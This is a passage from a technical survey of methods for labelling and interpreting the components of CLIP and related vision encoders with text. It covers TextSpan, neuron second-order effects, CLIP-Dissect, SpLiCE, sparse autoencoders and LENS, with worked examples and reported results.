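4. Remove the direction of r from every output, c ← c − (⟨c, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r, and from every text in the same way.
5. Repeat from step 3 until there are enough texts.

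This resembles principal component analysis, except that each direction must be the embedding of a text. Finding the best set of texts has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm picks texts one at a time.

Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1), and the candidates are "triangle" at (1, 0), "pyramid" at (0.8, 0.6) and "oval" at (0, 1).

| | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
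|---|---|---|
| "triangle" | 5.00 | 0 |
| "pyramid" | 4.52 | 0.36 |
| "oval" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In round 1, the dot products with "triangle" are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their variance of 5 is the highest, so "triangle" is picked first. Removing its direction sets every first coordinate to zero. The outputs become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "pyramid" becomes (0, 0.6). "Oval" now has the highest variance, so it is picked second. A simple ranking by variance would have put "pyramid" second, even though it mostly repeats "triangle".

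Because the algorithm uses variance, it ignores anything the head adds equally to every image, including a constant offset between image and text embeddings, which is one form of the modality gap. However, it can choose a text because the text's score is strongly negative for some images, so a label describes what a head's output varies with, not necessarily what makes the head most active.

Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the 3,498 image descriptions in the pool. To check that the chosen texts captured most of what the heads contribute, they kept only the part of each head's output that lay in the span of its 60 text directions and mean-ablated everything else. The large model still classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.3% normally. With the same number of directions per head, common English words and random directions gave lower accuracy.

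### Heads with and without a clear role

The table shows the first three descriptions that TextSpan chose for each of six heads in the large model, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 23.

| Head | Descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Minimalist white backdrop" | Colour |
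| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" | Counting |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" | Place |
| Layer 21, head 4 | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R" | Unclear |
| Layer 22, head 9 | "A photo of food", "delicate soap bubble play", "Dynamic and high-energy music performance" | Unclear |

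Searches for similar images that used a single head's output returned results that fit the head's role. A search with a colour head matched a black-and-white object to other black-and-white objects, and a search with a counting head matched a picture of two objects to other pictures of two objects. In another head, the output along the direction for "Photo taken in Paris, France" came mainly from patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

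Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons why some heads appear to lack a clear role. The head may have no coherent role, the pool of descriptions may not contain the right one, or several heads may have a role only in combination.

Heads with a coherent set of descriptions also tend to matter more. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had language models judge whether a head's first five descriptions fitted one concept. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, switching off the heads where all five fitted lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off those where at most one fitted lowered it only to 65.4%. Switching off random heads, equal in number to the coherent ones, also did much less damage. The difference was smaller in larger models, and it reversed in at least one case, where the incoherent heads of a ViT-B-16 trained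 on different data mattered more on the ten-class CIFAR-10.

Other evidence on specialisation is mixed. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues also found heads in late layers that read letters. In LLaVA, Basile and colleagues found that datasets with related subjects shared more of their specialised heads. But *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calls the heads of a vision transformer "minimally specialized". It tested whether a few of the 12 heads in a layer accounted for most of the layer's activity or contribution to the output. Both were only slightly more concentrated in heads than in random groups of the same dimensions, and the difference was well within the variation between images.

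Both results could be right. Nearly every image has colours and shapes, so a head for colour and a head for shape could both contribute to almost every image. Contributions would then be spread evenly over heads, even though each head had its own role.

### Removing heads that respond to the background

The labels help remove *spurious cues*, features that help a classifier only because they usually appear alongside the right answer. The Waterbirds dataset tests for reliance on such cues by pasting water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify birds whose background doesn't match their type.

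Gandelsman and colleagues used the TextSpan descriptions to pick out the heads for places and locations, then mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. As a control, they removed ten random heads in five trials and kept the best result. The table gives the lowest accuracy (in per cent) among the combinations of bird and background.

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
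| Best random removal | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Place heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

In the large model, accuracy for land birds on water rose by an impressive 25 points, while accuracy for water birds on water fell by just one. In the other two models, the gain over the control was only five or six points, and accuracy for water birds on water fell by about six to eight. Some loss on those images is natural, since the background had been helping the models classify them.

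The control matters because removing heads can improve CLIP for reasons unrelated to their labels. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads of a base-sized CLIP in turn and found that removing just one could raise average recall in an image-retrieval task by up to 1.2%. Removing all the individually harmful heads together helped further.

Reading descriptions for every head is slow, and Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Debiasing CLIP* that the results are often inconclusive. They instead use images where the bird and background conflict, and find the head that contributes most to the choice between the two classes in each image. Heads that appear more often when CLIP is wrong are probably tied to the background, and those that appear more often when it is right are probably tied to the bird. The method mean-ablates the background heads and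 strengthens the bird heads. Yeo and colleagues report gains of over 50% in worst-group accuracy over other training-free methods. The method doesn't require interpreting descriptions, but someone has to know which images contain the conflict or have CLIP guess.

### Segmentation from image positions

Summing the contributions over heads instead of positions gives a heat map for any text. On ImageNet-Segmentation, Gandelsman and colleagues made a heat map for the name of each image's class, subtracted the average heat map for all class names, and marked the positions above a threshold. The mIoU was 54.5, compared with 47.5 for the best of the earlier explanation methods they tested and 43.8 for raw attention. The labels therefore have some connection to the right parts of the image, though ConceptAttention, using Flux, later did much better on the same images.

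### Neurons that act through later heads

A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer. It has an activation at each image position, and when active, it adds a fixed vector to that position. The direct effects of these layers are nearly constant across images, so decomposing the embedding as before reveals little about neurons. Switching off a neuron isn't very informative either, because many neurons hold similar information and later layers can compensate for the loss.

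Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead followed what a neuron writes through the later attention heads and from there to the output. They call this the *second-order effect*:

φ(I) = Σ_{l′} Σ_h (Σ_i p_i a_i) P W w

The outer sums cover every head h in every attention layer l′ after the neuron. At position i, p_i is the neuron's activation and a_i is the attention that the class token gives to this position in that head. The vector w is what the neuron writes, and W is the head's combined matrix. If the neuron's activation is 3 at a patch with an attention weight of 0.4, 1 at a patch with a weight of 0.1, and 0 elsewhere, the neuron adds 1.3 times PWw to the image embedding through this head. PWw is the same for every image.

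Removing these effects for all the neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer, base-sized CLIP reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Fixing the neurons' activations at their averages reduced it only to 52.3%, even though this blocks all of their effects rather than one kind. The damage is smaller because later layers can respond to the change and partly make up for it. Both drops show that feed-forward layers matter far more than their direct effects suggested.

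Gandelsman and colleagues found two regularities that make it possible to label individual neurons:

- *Each neuron matters for few images.* Its second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of them. Removing the effect from the other images hardly changed accuracy.
- *Each neuron has roughly one direction.* Replacing each effect with a multiple of a single fixed vector also made very little difference to accuracy, although in layer 9 that direction explained only 48% of the variance.

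They then wrote each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings, using orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse-coding algorithm. The candidate texts were common English words or about 28,000 descriptions of ImageNet classes. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy was close to the original.

Many neurons had several unrelated meanings. The main words for one were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects included both cars and boats. Another combined snow with holiday services, which tend to appear in the same season.

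This suggests a way to fool CLIP. If a neuron pushes an image towards "deer" and also responds to some unrelated objects, adding those objects to a picture of a dog might make CLIP classify it as a deer. Gandelsman and colleagues collected words for such objects from 100 neurons for each pair of classes, had a language model write prompts with them, and generated the pictures with DeepFloyd IF. The table shows how many pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. The last column uses words whose embeddings are closest to the difference between the two classes, without using neurons.

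| Object shown → CLIP's answer | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Closest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship → car | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → car | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The success rates are mostly low, but the labels predicted errors on new pictures, and words from random neurons almost never worked. This is stronger evidence for the labels than a list of plausible words. For birds and frogs, the advantage over the closest words is within the variation between runs.

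The neurons also gave slightly better segmentations than the heads (an mIoU of 59.0 against 58.1 in the same comparison). The second-order effect treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how a neuron can change where later heads attend by changing their queries and keys. It also ignores the influence of neurons on one another.

### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet versions of CLIP

Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet, an older design built from convolutions. A ResNet also has residual connections, but after each addition it sets negative numbers to zero, so the output is no longer a sum of what the layers contributed. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore studied only the last convolutional layer and the attention layer that follows it. The image embedding is a sum over pairs of neurons n and heads h:

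M(I) = Σ_n Σ_h (Σ_i a_i z_i) W_{n,h}

where z_i is the neuron's activation at position i, a_i is the head's attention to that position, and W_{n,h} is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron.

Bu and Gandelsman report the same accuracy, 70.7%, with and without reducing each neuron-head pair to a single direction. This follows from the formula, since the part in brackets is a number and W_{n,h} is fixed. A whole neuron's contribution, however, mixes the directions of all 48 heads, and accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction per neuron and 70.0% with four.

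Relatively few neuron-head pairs account for most of the model's accuracy. Keeping the top 20% and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Some pairs were more specific than their neuron. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its pair with head 21 responded most to butterflies on clothing. Other pairs still had several meanings.

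To segment images, Bu and Gandelsman chose the 20,000 pairs closest to each class name and multiplied each neuron's activation map by its head's heat map. On PASCAL Context, a dataset with many classes per image, this scored an mIoU of 26.2, compared with 24.7 for heads alone, 16.5 for neurons alone, and 22.8 for the best earlier method for the same ResNet. A method for ViT versions of CLIP reached 40.1, so the pairs are more useful for understanding ResNets than for segmentation.

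The pairs can also be used to monitor a dataset. In photographs of cars from different years, the five pairs closest to "yellow" contributed more in years with more yellow cars (a correlation of 0.85). For "convertible", the correlation was 0.71.

### Image encoders trained without text

All these methods need a shared embedding space. Many image encoders don't have one, including DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet labels, and DINO, which was trained on images alone. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to such models in two steps.

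First, a program works backwards from the final vector through the model's computations, splitting every linear operation into a sum and stopping at the first non-linear one. This gives the contributions of attention heads and feed-forward layers without requiring a new derivation for each model architecture.

Second, each component i gets its own linear map f_i into CLIP's space. Training adjusts the maps to minimise

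1 − cos(Σ_i f_i(c_i), z_CLIP) + λ Σ_i ‖f_iᵀ f_i − I‖

averaged over ImageNet images, where c_i is the component's contribution and z_CLIP is CLIP's embedding of the same image. The first part makes the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's embedding. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch a minor feature until it looked like the component's main role. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the maps are to preserve the relative sizes of features, both within and between components, they must all be rotations or reflections with a common scale.

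DeiT allowed a direct test of the mapping, because its classifier has a vector for every ImageNet class in DeiT's own space. The researchers ran TextSpan once with those vectors and once with CLIP's embeddings of the class names after the mapping. On average, 18.5% of each component's ten labels matched exactly between the two runs, compared with 15.5% without the rotation term and 8% with one map for all components. With 1,000 classes, 18.5% is far above chance, and some of the mismatched labels were near-synonyms. Still, most of the labels changed, so any one label for a mapped component is quite uncertain.

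Roles were also more spread out in these models. When the researchers removed layers from the end, accuracy dropped quickly in CLIP but fell gradually in the models trained on ImageNet, reaching zero only after more than half the layers were gone. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore score every component for every feature instead of giving each component one role. They describe a feature such as "pattern" with a few examples ("spotted", "striped"), project the component's contribution and the whole embedding onto the space these texts span, and compute the correlation between the two projections.

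Removing the ten components most specific to "location" raised worst-group accuracy on a cleaned-up version of Waterbirds in all six models tested. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP, from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO and from 73.3% to 81.5% for DeiT. Removing ten random components would be a useful control here too, since random removal accounted for some of the gain in CLIP.

Training fits the maps to CLIP, so the maps could create the roles they appear to reveal. To address this, the researchers used the maps only to choose components, then searched for similar images with the original vectors. For a leopard-print handbag, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. The specialisation must therefore exist in the original model, at least in these examples.

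### CLIP-Dissect

There is a simpler approach that doesn't decompose anything. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label a neuron in any vision network by finding a word whose match with a set of images follows the same pattern as the neuron's activations:

1. Choose a set of images, which don't need labels, and a list of concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every image against every concept.
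2. Run the images through the network under study and record the neuron's average activation on each.
3. Give the neuron the concept whose scores are most similar to its activations.

How one measures similarity in step 3 matters a lot. Plain cosine similarity works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A better choice is

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

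where B is the set of images that activate the neuron most, p(t | B) is the product of the probabilities that CLIP gives to concept t for those images, and p(t) is the average of that product over all the neurons in the layer. Suppose B has two images, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 for "dog" and 0.5 and 0.5 for "animal". The products are 0.20 and 0.25, so "animal" fits slightly better. But if the layer's averages are 0.01 for "dog" and 0.10 for "animal", the scores with λ = 1 are log 20 and log 2.5, or 3.0 and 0.9. "Dog" wins because "animal" would suit many other neurons as well.

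Oikarinen and Weng's final version, SoftWPMI, treats membership of B as uncertain. The top image belongs to B with probability 0.998, the hundredth with 0.97, and images ranked below the hundredth with 0. An image with a near-zero probability for the concept can then lower the score by at most about 6, whereas in the strict version one such image could rule the concept out.

They tested the method on the last layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for a known ImageNet class. With the class names as the candidate labels, SoftWPMI found the exact name for 95% of neurons, while cosine similarity found it for 16%. Accuracy fell to 46% when the images came from CIFAR-100. That dataset has no pictures of dogs, yet the method named the correct breed for 46 of the 118 neurons that detect dog breeds. Labelling five layers took under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for a method that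 writes captions and over four hours for one that compares activations with outlined objects.

The last layer is the easiest case because training made each of its neurons match a named class. Among 500 randomly chosen neurons, an average of 65.5% had descriptions that matched well. The method averages over positions, which makes small or local patterns harder to detect. It also depends on CLIP understanding the images, which it may not do in fields such as astronomy.

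CLIP-Dissect shows which images activate a neuron, whereas the decompositions show what a component adds to the embedding. A neuron could respond reliably to dogs but have almost no influence on the output.

### Labels limited to the list

All these methods choose labels from a supplied list, and the list can change the result considerably. When Oikarinen and Weng labelled the last layer of ResNet-50 with the 3,000 most common English words, the average similarity between the labels and the true class names was 0.42 (1 means identical). It rose to 0.53 with 20,000 words and 0.97 with the class names themselves.

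The list of descriptions can also favour certain findings. After seeing their first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the kinds that had come up, such as colours and letters. The top five descriptions for a head that varies with colour could then all be colours, while a head for something equally specific but rarer in the list, such as camera angle, would get a more mixed set. How coherent a head's labels are therefore depends partly on how well the list covers its role. The head relevance vectors for image generators have the same limitation.

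A longer list doesn't always help. Bu and Gandelsman used 30,000 words, including "butterfly", but the description of the pair for butterflies on clothing contained no word for clothing. The pair's direction was also much closer to the embedding of "butterfly" than to that of "butterfly clothing". They noticed the more specific meaning by looking at the images to which the pair contributed most.

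A simple way to test a head's label is to delete the winning concept from the list of descriptions and run the method again. If the colour head's new labels are incoherent without the colour descriptions, its original label is meaningful. If the new labels look just as convincing, the original ones were weaker evidence than they seemed.

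## Describing image embeddings and learned features in words

TextSpan and CLIP-Dissect label parts of an encoder. Researchers also use the text encoder to describe the embedding of a single image, or the features that a small extra network learns from many embeddings. The obvious method is to embed a long list of words and keep the ones closest to the embedding or feature vector, but these words can be poor descriptions because of the modality gap between image and text embeddings.

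### The modality gap

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) measured this gap on COCO photographs and captions in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. Pairs of photographs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, and so did pairs of captions. The average between photographs and captions was close to zero.

An example shows how this can spoil a description. Suppose each embedding has four numbers. The first stands for dogs, the second stands for grass, the third is large for all images, and the fourth is large for all texts.

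| | Dog | Grass | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Photo of a lawn | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "grass" | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "snapshot" | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two photos have a similarity of 0.64, while the dog photo and the word "dog" have only 0.36. The nearest word to both the dog photo and the lawn photo is "snapshot", which has a similarity of 0.48 to the dog photo. It is the nearest because its embedding points partly in the direction that all image embeddings share.

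Centring fixes this by subtracting the average photo embedding from each photo's embedding and the average word embedding from each word's, then scaling each result back to length 1. The dog photo now has a similarity of 0.87 with "dog", 0 with "snapshot" and −0.87 with "grass".

Centring removes only an offset shared by all images or all texts, and some of the mismatch seems to vary by concept. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found the direction that best marked each of 65 COCO categories among image embeddings, and separately among caption embeddings. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511 (a similarity of about 0.49). Image features from two separately trained networks were closer to each other than image features were to text features, so variation between training runs doesn't fully explain the distance. Lee and colleagues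 didn't test labels, but with a mismatch this large, the word closest to an image feature could easily be the wrong one.

### SpLiCE

Bhalla and colleagues' method, SpLiCE, describes an image as a weighted sum of a few words:

1. Take the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset used to train many versions of CLIP. Drop near-duplicates.
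2. Embed these concepts, centre them and scale them to length 1. They form the columns of a matrix C.
3. Centre and scale the image's embedding in the same way, using the average image embedding. Call the result z.
4. Find the weights w, none of them negative, that minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁.

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer words. Bhalla and colleagues don't allow negative weights because it isn't clear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean.

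For example, let z be (0.8, 0.6, 0), "dog" (1, 0, 0), "grass" (0, 1, 0) and "puppy" (0.8, 0, 0.6).

| | Similarity to the image | Weight with λ = 0.2 | Weight with λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "puppy" | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| "grass" | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0 |

A list of nearest words would rank "puppy" above "grass". SpLiCE leaves out "puppy" because "dog" already explains most of what "puppy" would.

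The method assumes that CLIP embeddings are additive, so that the embedding of a picture of a dog on grass is roughly "dog" plus "grass". Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas. The best weighted sum of the two separate embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the embedding of the combined picture. The same comparison for two captions joined together gave 0.88. The assumption is reasonable but far from exact, especially for images.

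To measure how much information the words preserve, they turned each sum back into an embedding and used it for classification without further training. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, the accuracy was (in per cent):

| | Caltech101 | SUN397 | STL10 | VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90 | 67 | 96 | 92 |
| SpLiCE | 86 | 66 | 96 | 83 |

SpLiCE matched CLIP's 55.2% accuracy on ImageNet when it used 512 concepts, as many as there are numbers in the embedding, but few people would want to read a description that long. Bhalla and colleagues recommend using 10 to 30 concepts.

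Averaging the weights over a class can show what tends to appear in a dataset's images of that class. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In ImageNet, the concept "lilac flowers" was associated with monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the class's validation images contained purple flowers.

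However, the weights describe CLIP's embedding, so an odd concept may come from CLIP rather than the dataset. For ImageNet's "kimono" class, the seventh most common concept was "doll", although every picture showed a real person. Someone has to look at the images to find out which is the source.

### Learning features first and naming them afterwards

SpLiCE starts from words and estimates how much of each word's concept an image contains. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own directions from the embeddings, and researchers name them afterwards. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as the difference between a fixed dictionary and a learned one.

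Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings. For an embedding a, it computes

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ a), â = W_Dᵀ h

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each number in h is the activation of one feature, and â is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖â − a‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which is almost the same objective as SpLiCE's, except that it also learns the directions. Each feature has a vector p in W_D, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Its name is the word v whose text embedding T(v) has the highest cosine similarity to p. Rao and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words.

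The features kept nearly all the information that a classifier needs. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a linear classifier reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet using only the features and 73.3% using the full embedding. This result doesn't show whether the features' names are accurate, since the classifier would work equally well if every name were wrong.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether each feature responds to one kind of thing. Their score is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured by a separate image encoder (DINOv2) and weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. In an autoencoder with as many features as the CLIP layer had neurons, about 90% of the features scored higher than the neurons did, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more features.

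People mostly agreed with the score. When shown the top 16 images for each of two features, they picked the higher-scoring feature as the more focused one in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were almost equal and 93.5% when they were very different.

More focused features reconstruct the embeddings less accurately. With only one active feature per image, the reconstruction explained 31.3% of the variance. With 20, it explained 66.8%, and with 50, it explained 74.9%.

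### Features that respond to only one modality

Rao and colleagues compare an image feature directly with text embeddings, so the modality gap could affect the names they give features. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on images and captions together, using CLIP and three other models. Almost all the activation went to features that responded only to images or only to text, so a concept such as surfboards tended to have one feature for pictures and others for captions.

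Surprisingly, many of these features had directions that separated images from text poorly. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder keeping only the strongest few features for each input. If images tend to score slightly higher on a feature than captions do, the autoencoder may select it almost exclusively for images.

Lee and colleagues argue that forcing a concept's image and text features to share one direction makes the reconstruction worse. They instead train one autoencoder per modality, then pair features that tend to be active on matching images and captions. With the paired features, the right caption came first in 16.0% of searches, compared with 6.1% for a single shared autoencoder and 7.1% for the better of two methods that force the features to align. An image feature might also be named by reading the captions that activate its partner. That would avoid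 comparing directions across the gap between modalities, though they used the pairs for search rather than for naming.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids the problem by training CLIP itself to produce sparse embeddings. The usual image-text objective shapes the features directly, so they still respond to both modalities.

### Steering with features

If a feature represents pencils, increasing its activation should make the model behave as if it saw a pencil. Pach and colleagues tested this in LLaVA, which reads images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, asked for a short love poem, and raised a "pencil" feature in the image encoder. As the activation increased, the poem began to mention attributes of pencils, and eventually it was only about pencils. Lowering a "knife" feature made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives in a photograph while it still described the strawberries.

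They also asked for a one-word description of the white image while raising each of 1,000 features in turn. The average CLIP similarity between the answer and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet pictures had a similarity of 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones, so the increase from steering was about half the difference between correct and random names.

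Most features in CLIP can't be steered this precisely. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raised one feature at a time and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature scores about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten. Of 12,000 features in one layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 scored close to 1. The rest had little effect or spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands.

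Joseph and colleagues examined a quarter of the layer's features and found ones that could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the 5,000 words. A quarter of the layer's neurons covered only about 50. The proportion that could be steered was similar for both, so the features' advantage comes mainly from the autoencoder having many more of them than the layer has neurons. A feature can also score well while promoting unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization" in their example, so a high score doesn't guarantee that it has a single meaning.

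### Testing the labels

A quick test is whether a component's labels agree with one another, which Madasu and colleagues checked for attention heads. A harder test is whether different labelling methods agree, and most of Balasubramanian and colleagues' labels for DeiT failed it. Rao and colleagues also tried removing the word chosen as a feature's label. Without "bridge", one of their bridge features became "prague" and another "lisbon". The new labels are clearly worse, which suggests that "bridge" was meaningful. But both cities have well-known bridges, so a user who had seen only the new labels might have found them convincing.

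In Rao and colleagues' user study, people looked at the images that most activated a feature and rated whether the images had something in common and whether the feature's name described it. The features scored higher on both than CLIP's own neurons with names from CLIP-Dissect. People saw less in common among the images when the feature's vector was less similar to its name's embedding, and many of the features with the lowest similarity represented nothing that people could recognise. Published lists of named features should include this similarity, since it takes no extra work to obtain.

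The top images can make a label look more reliable than it is. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept directions trained on labelled data, mainly in Llama 3.2 Vision. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the image tokens that belonged to a concept had activations above the 98th percentile for tokens from images without it. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the direction for "person" was fairly active on the dog.

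The strongest activations were much more reliable. The table gives F1 scores for detecting whether an image contains a concept.

| Method | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Strongest activations only | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

These directions came from labelled examples rather than a text encoder, so the concept was known in advance and a wrong name can't explain the errors. Even when a direction is named correctly, a moderate activation is weak evidence that the concept is present.

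Rao and colleagues tested names from the text encoder on SUN Attributes, a dataset of scenes with human labels. They named their features with the dataset's attributes and compared the features' predictions with the labels. The predictions had a Jaccard index (intersection over union) of 18.3 out of 100, while searching with CLIP directly for each attribute's name scored 22.0. If someone already knows which attribute they want to find, searching with CLIP may work better than looking for a feature with that name.

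Another test is to intervene on a feature and see whether the output changes as the feature's name implies. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had a background that matched the bird. The classifier used five features per class. They then either kept only the features with bird-related names or removed only those features. The table shows accuracy in percent.

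| | Land bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on land | Water bird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 71.3 | 57.5 | 98.6 | 93.3 |
| Only bird features | 86.6 | 71.3 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| No bird features | 28.5 | 28.8 | 95.0 | 85.8 |

This is good evidence for the names as a group. Without the bird features, the classifier still did well when the background matched the bird and very badly when it didn't, which is what we would expect if the other features represented the background. The result is weaker evidence for any single name, because it would be the same if a feature called "duck" represented herons.

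Bhalla and colleagues tested a single concept by setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in SpLiCE descriptions of celebrity photographs. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%, so removing the words mainly affected the concept they name. We can't tell whether other words still carried information about glasses without knowing how many of the people wore them. If half did, guessing would score 50%, and 69% would mean that some information remained.

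### What the vocabulary leaves out

Like TextSpan and CLIP-Dissect, SpLiCE can use only the words in its vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't identify. Adding the class names to the vocabulary significantly improved accuracy on ImageNet.

The reconstructions often resembled CLIP's original embeddings no more closely than reconstructions from 15,000 random directions did, even though they were much better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues think they fall short because CLIP also encodes things that aren't part of an image's meaning, such as camera orientation or lighting. That may well explain most of the error, but the error would look the same if the reconstructions were missing meaningful content that the vocabulary had no word for.

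Sparse autoencoders partly address this objection. They find features without using a vocabulary, so they can find a feature that has no good name, and a person can look at the images that activate it. Rao and colleagues found pairs of features that shared the name "bridge" but responded to different kinds of bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature received the correct name.

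The features may be least dependable for rare concepts, which a vocabulary is also most likely to miss. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same embeddings with different random seeds and matched their 4,096 features as closely as possible. The average similarity between matched features was only 0.16, where 1 means identical, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. Common concepts such as "red" appeared in every run, while a feature for a rare concept such as yaks could be coherent in one run and absent from another. The model may therefore still represent a concept even if an autoencoder has no feature for it.

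### Neighbourhoods instead of directions

SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders both assume that a concept's direction has the same meaning everywhere in the space. *Through the LENS* (Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, LENS, divides the space into thousands of neighbourhoods, each with its own centre and its own few directions. LENS works on the vectors inside models that answer in text, where image and text tokens share one residual stream.

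The underlying model is a mixture of factor analysers. A vector x in neighbourhood k is

x = μ_k + W_k z_k + ε

where μ_k is the centre, W_k holds the local directions, z_k gives the position along them and ε is noise. Kachko and colleagues used 8,192 neighbourhoods with ten directions each. Every vector belongs to each neighbourhood with some probability, which depends on how common the neighbourhood is and how well it fits the vector. If two neighbourhoods are equally common and the vector is three times as likely under the first, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

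They fitted a separate mixture at each of three layers in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using equal numbers of image and text tokens from each captioned picture. They called a neighbourhood *mixed* if each modality made up less than 80% of its tokens.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 | 61 | 128 |

In LLaVA, image and text representations start apart and gradually come together. In Qwen3-VL, they mix early, separate, and then partly mix again, perhaps because the model feeds image features into several of its early layers. Even at its peak, mixing affects less than 6% of neighbourhoods, so the modality gap persists inside these models too.

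Local positions can also match images with words better than raw vectors can. One test involved matching a photograph from each of 1,000 ImageNet classes with an image of the class's written name. In the late layer of Qwen3-VL, the correct match ranked first in 14.9% of cases with raw vectors and 48.6% with LENS coordinates. LLaVA stayed below 5%.

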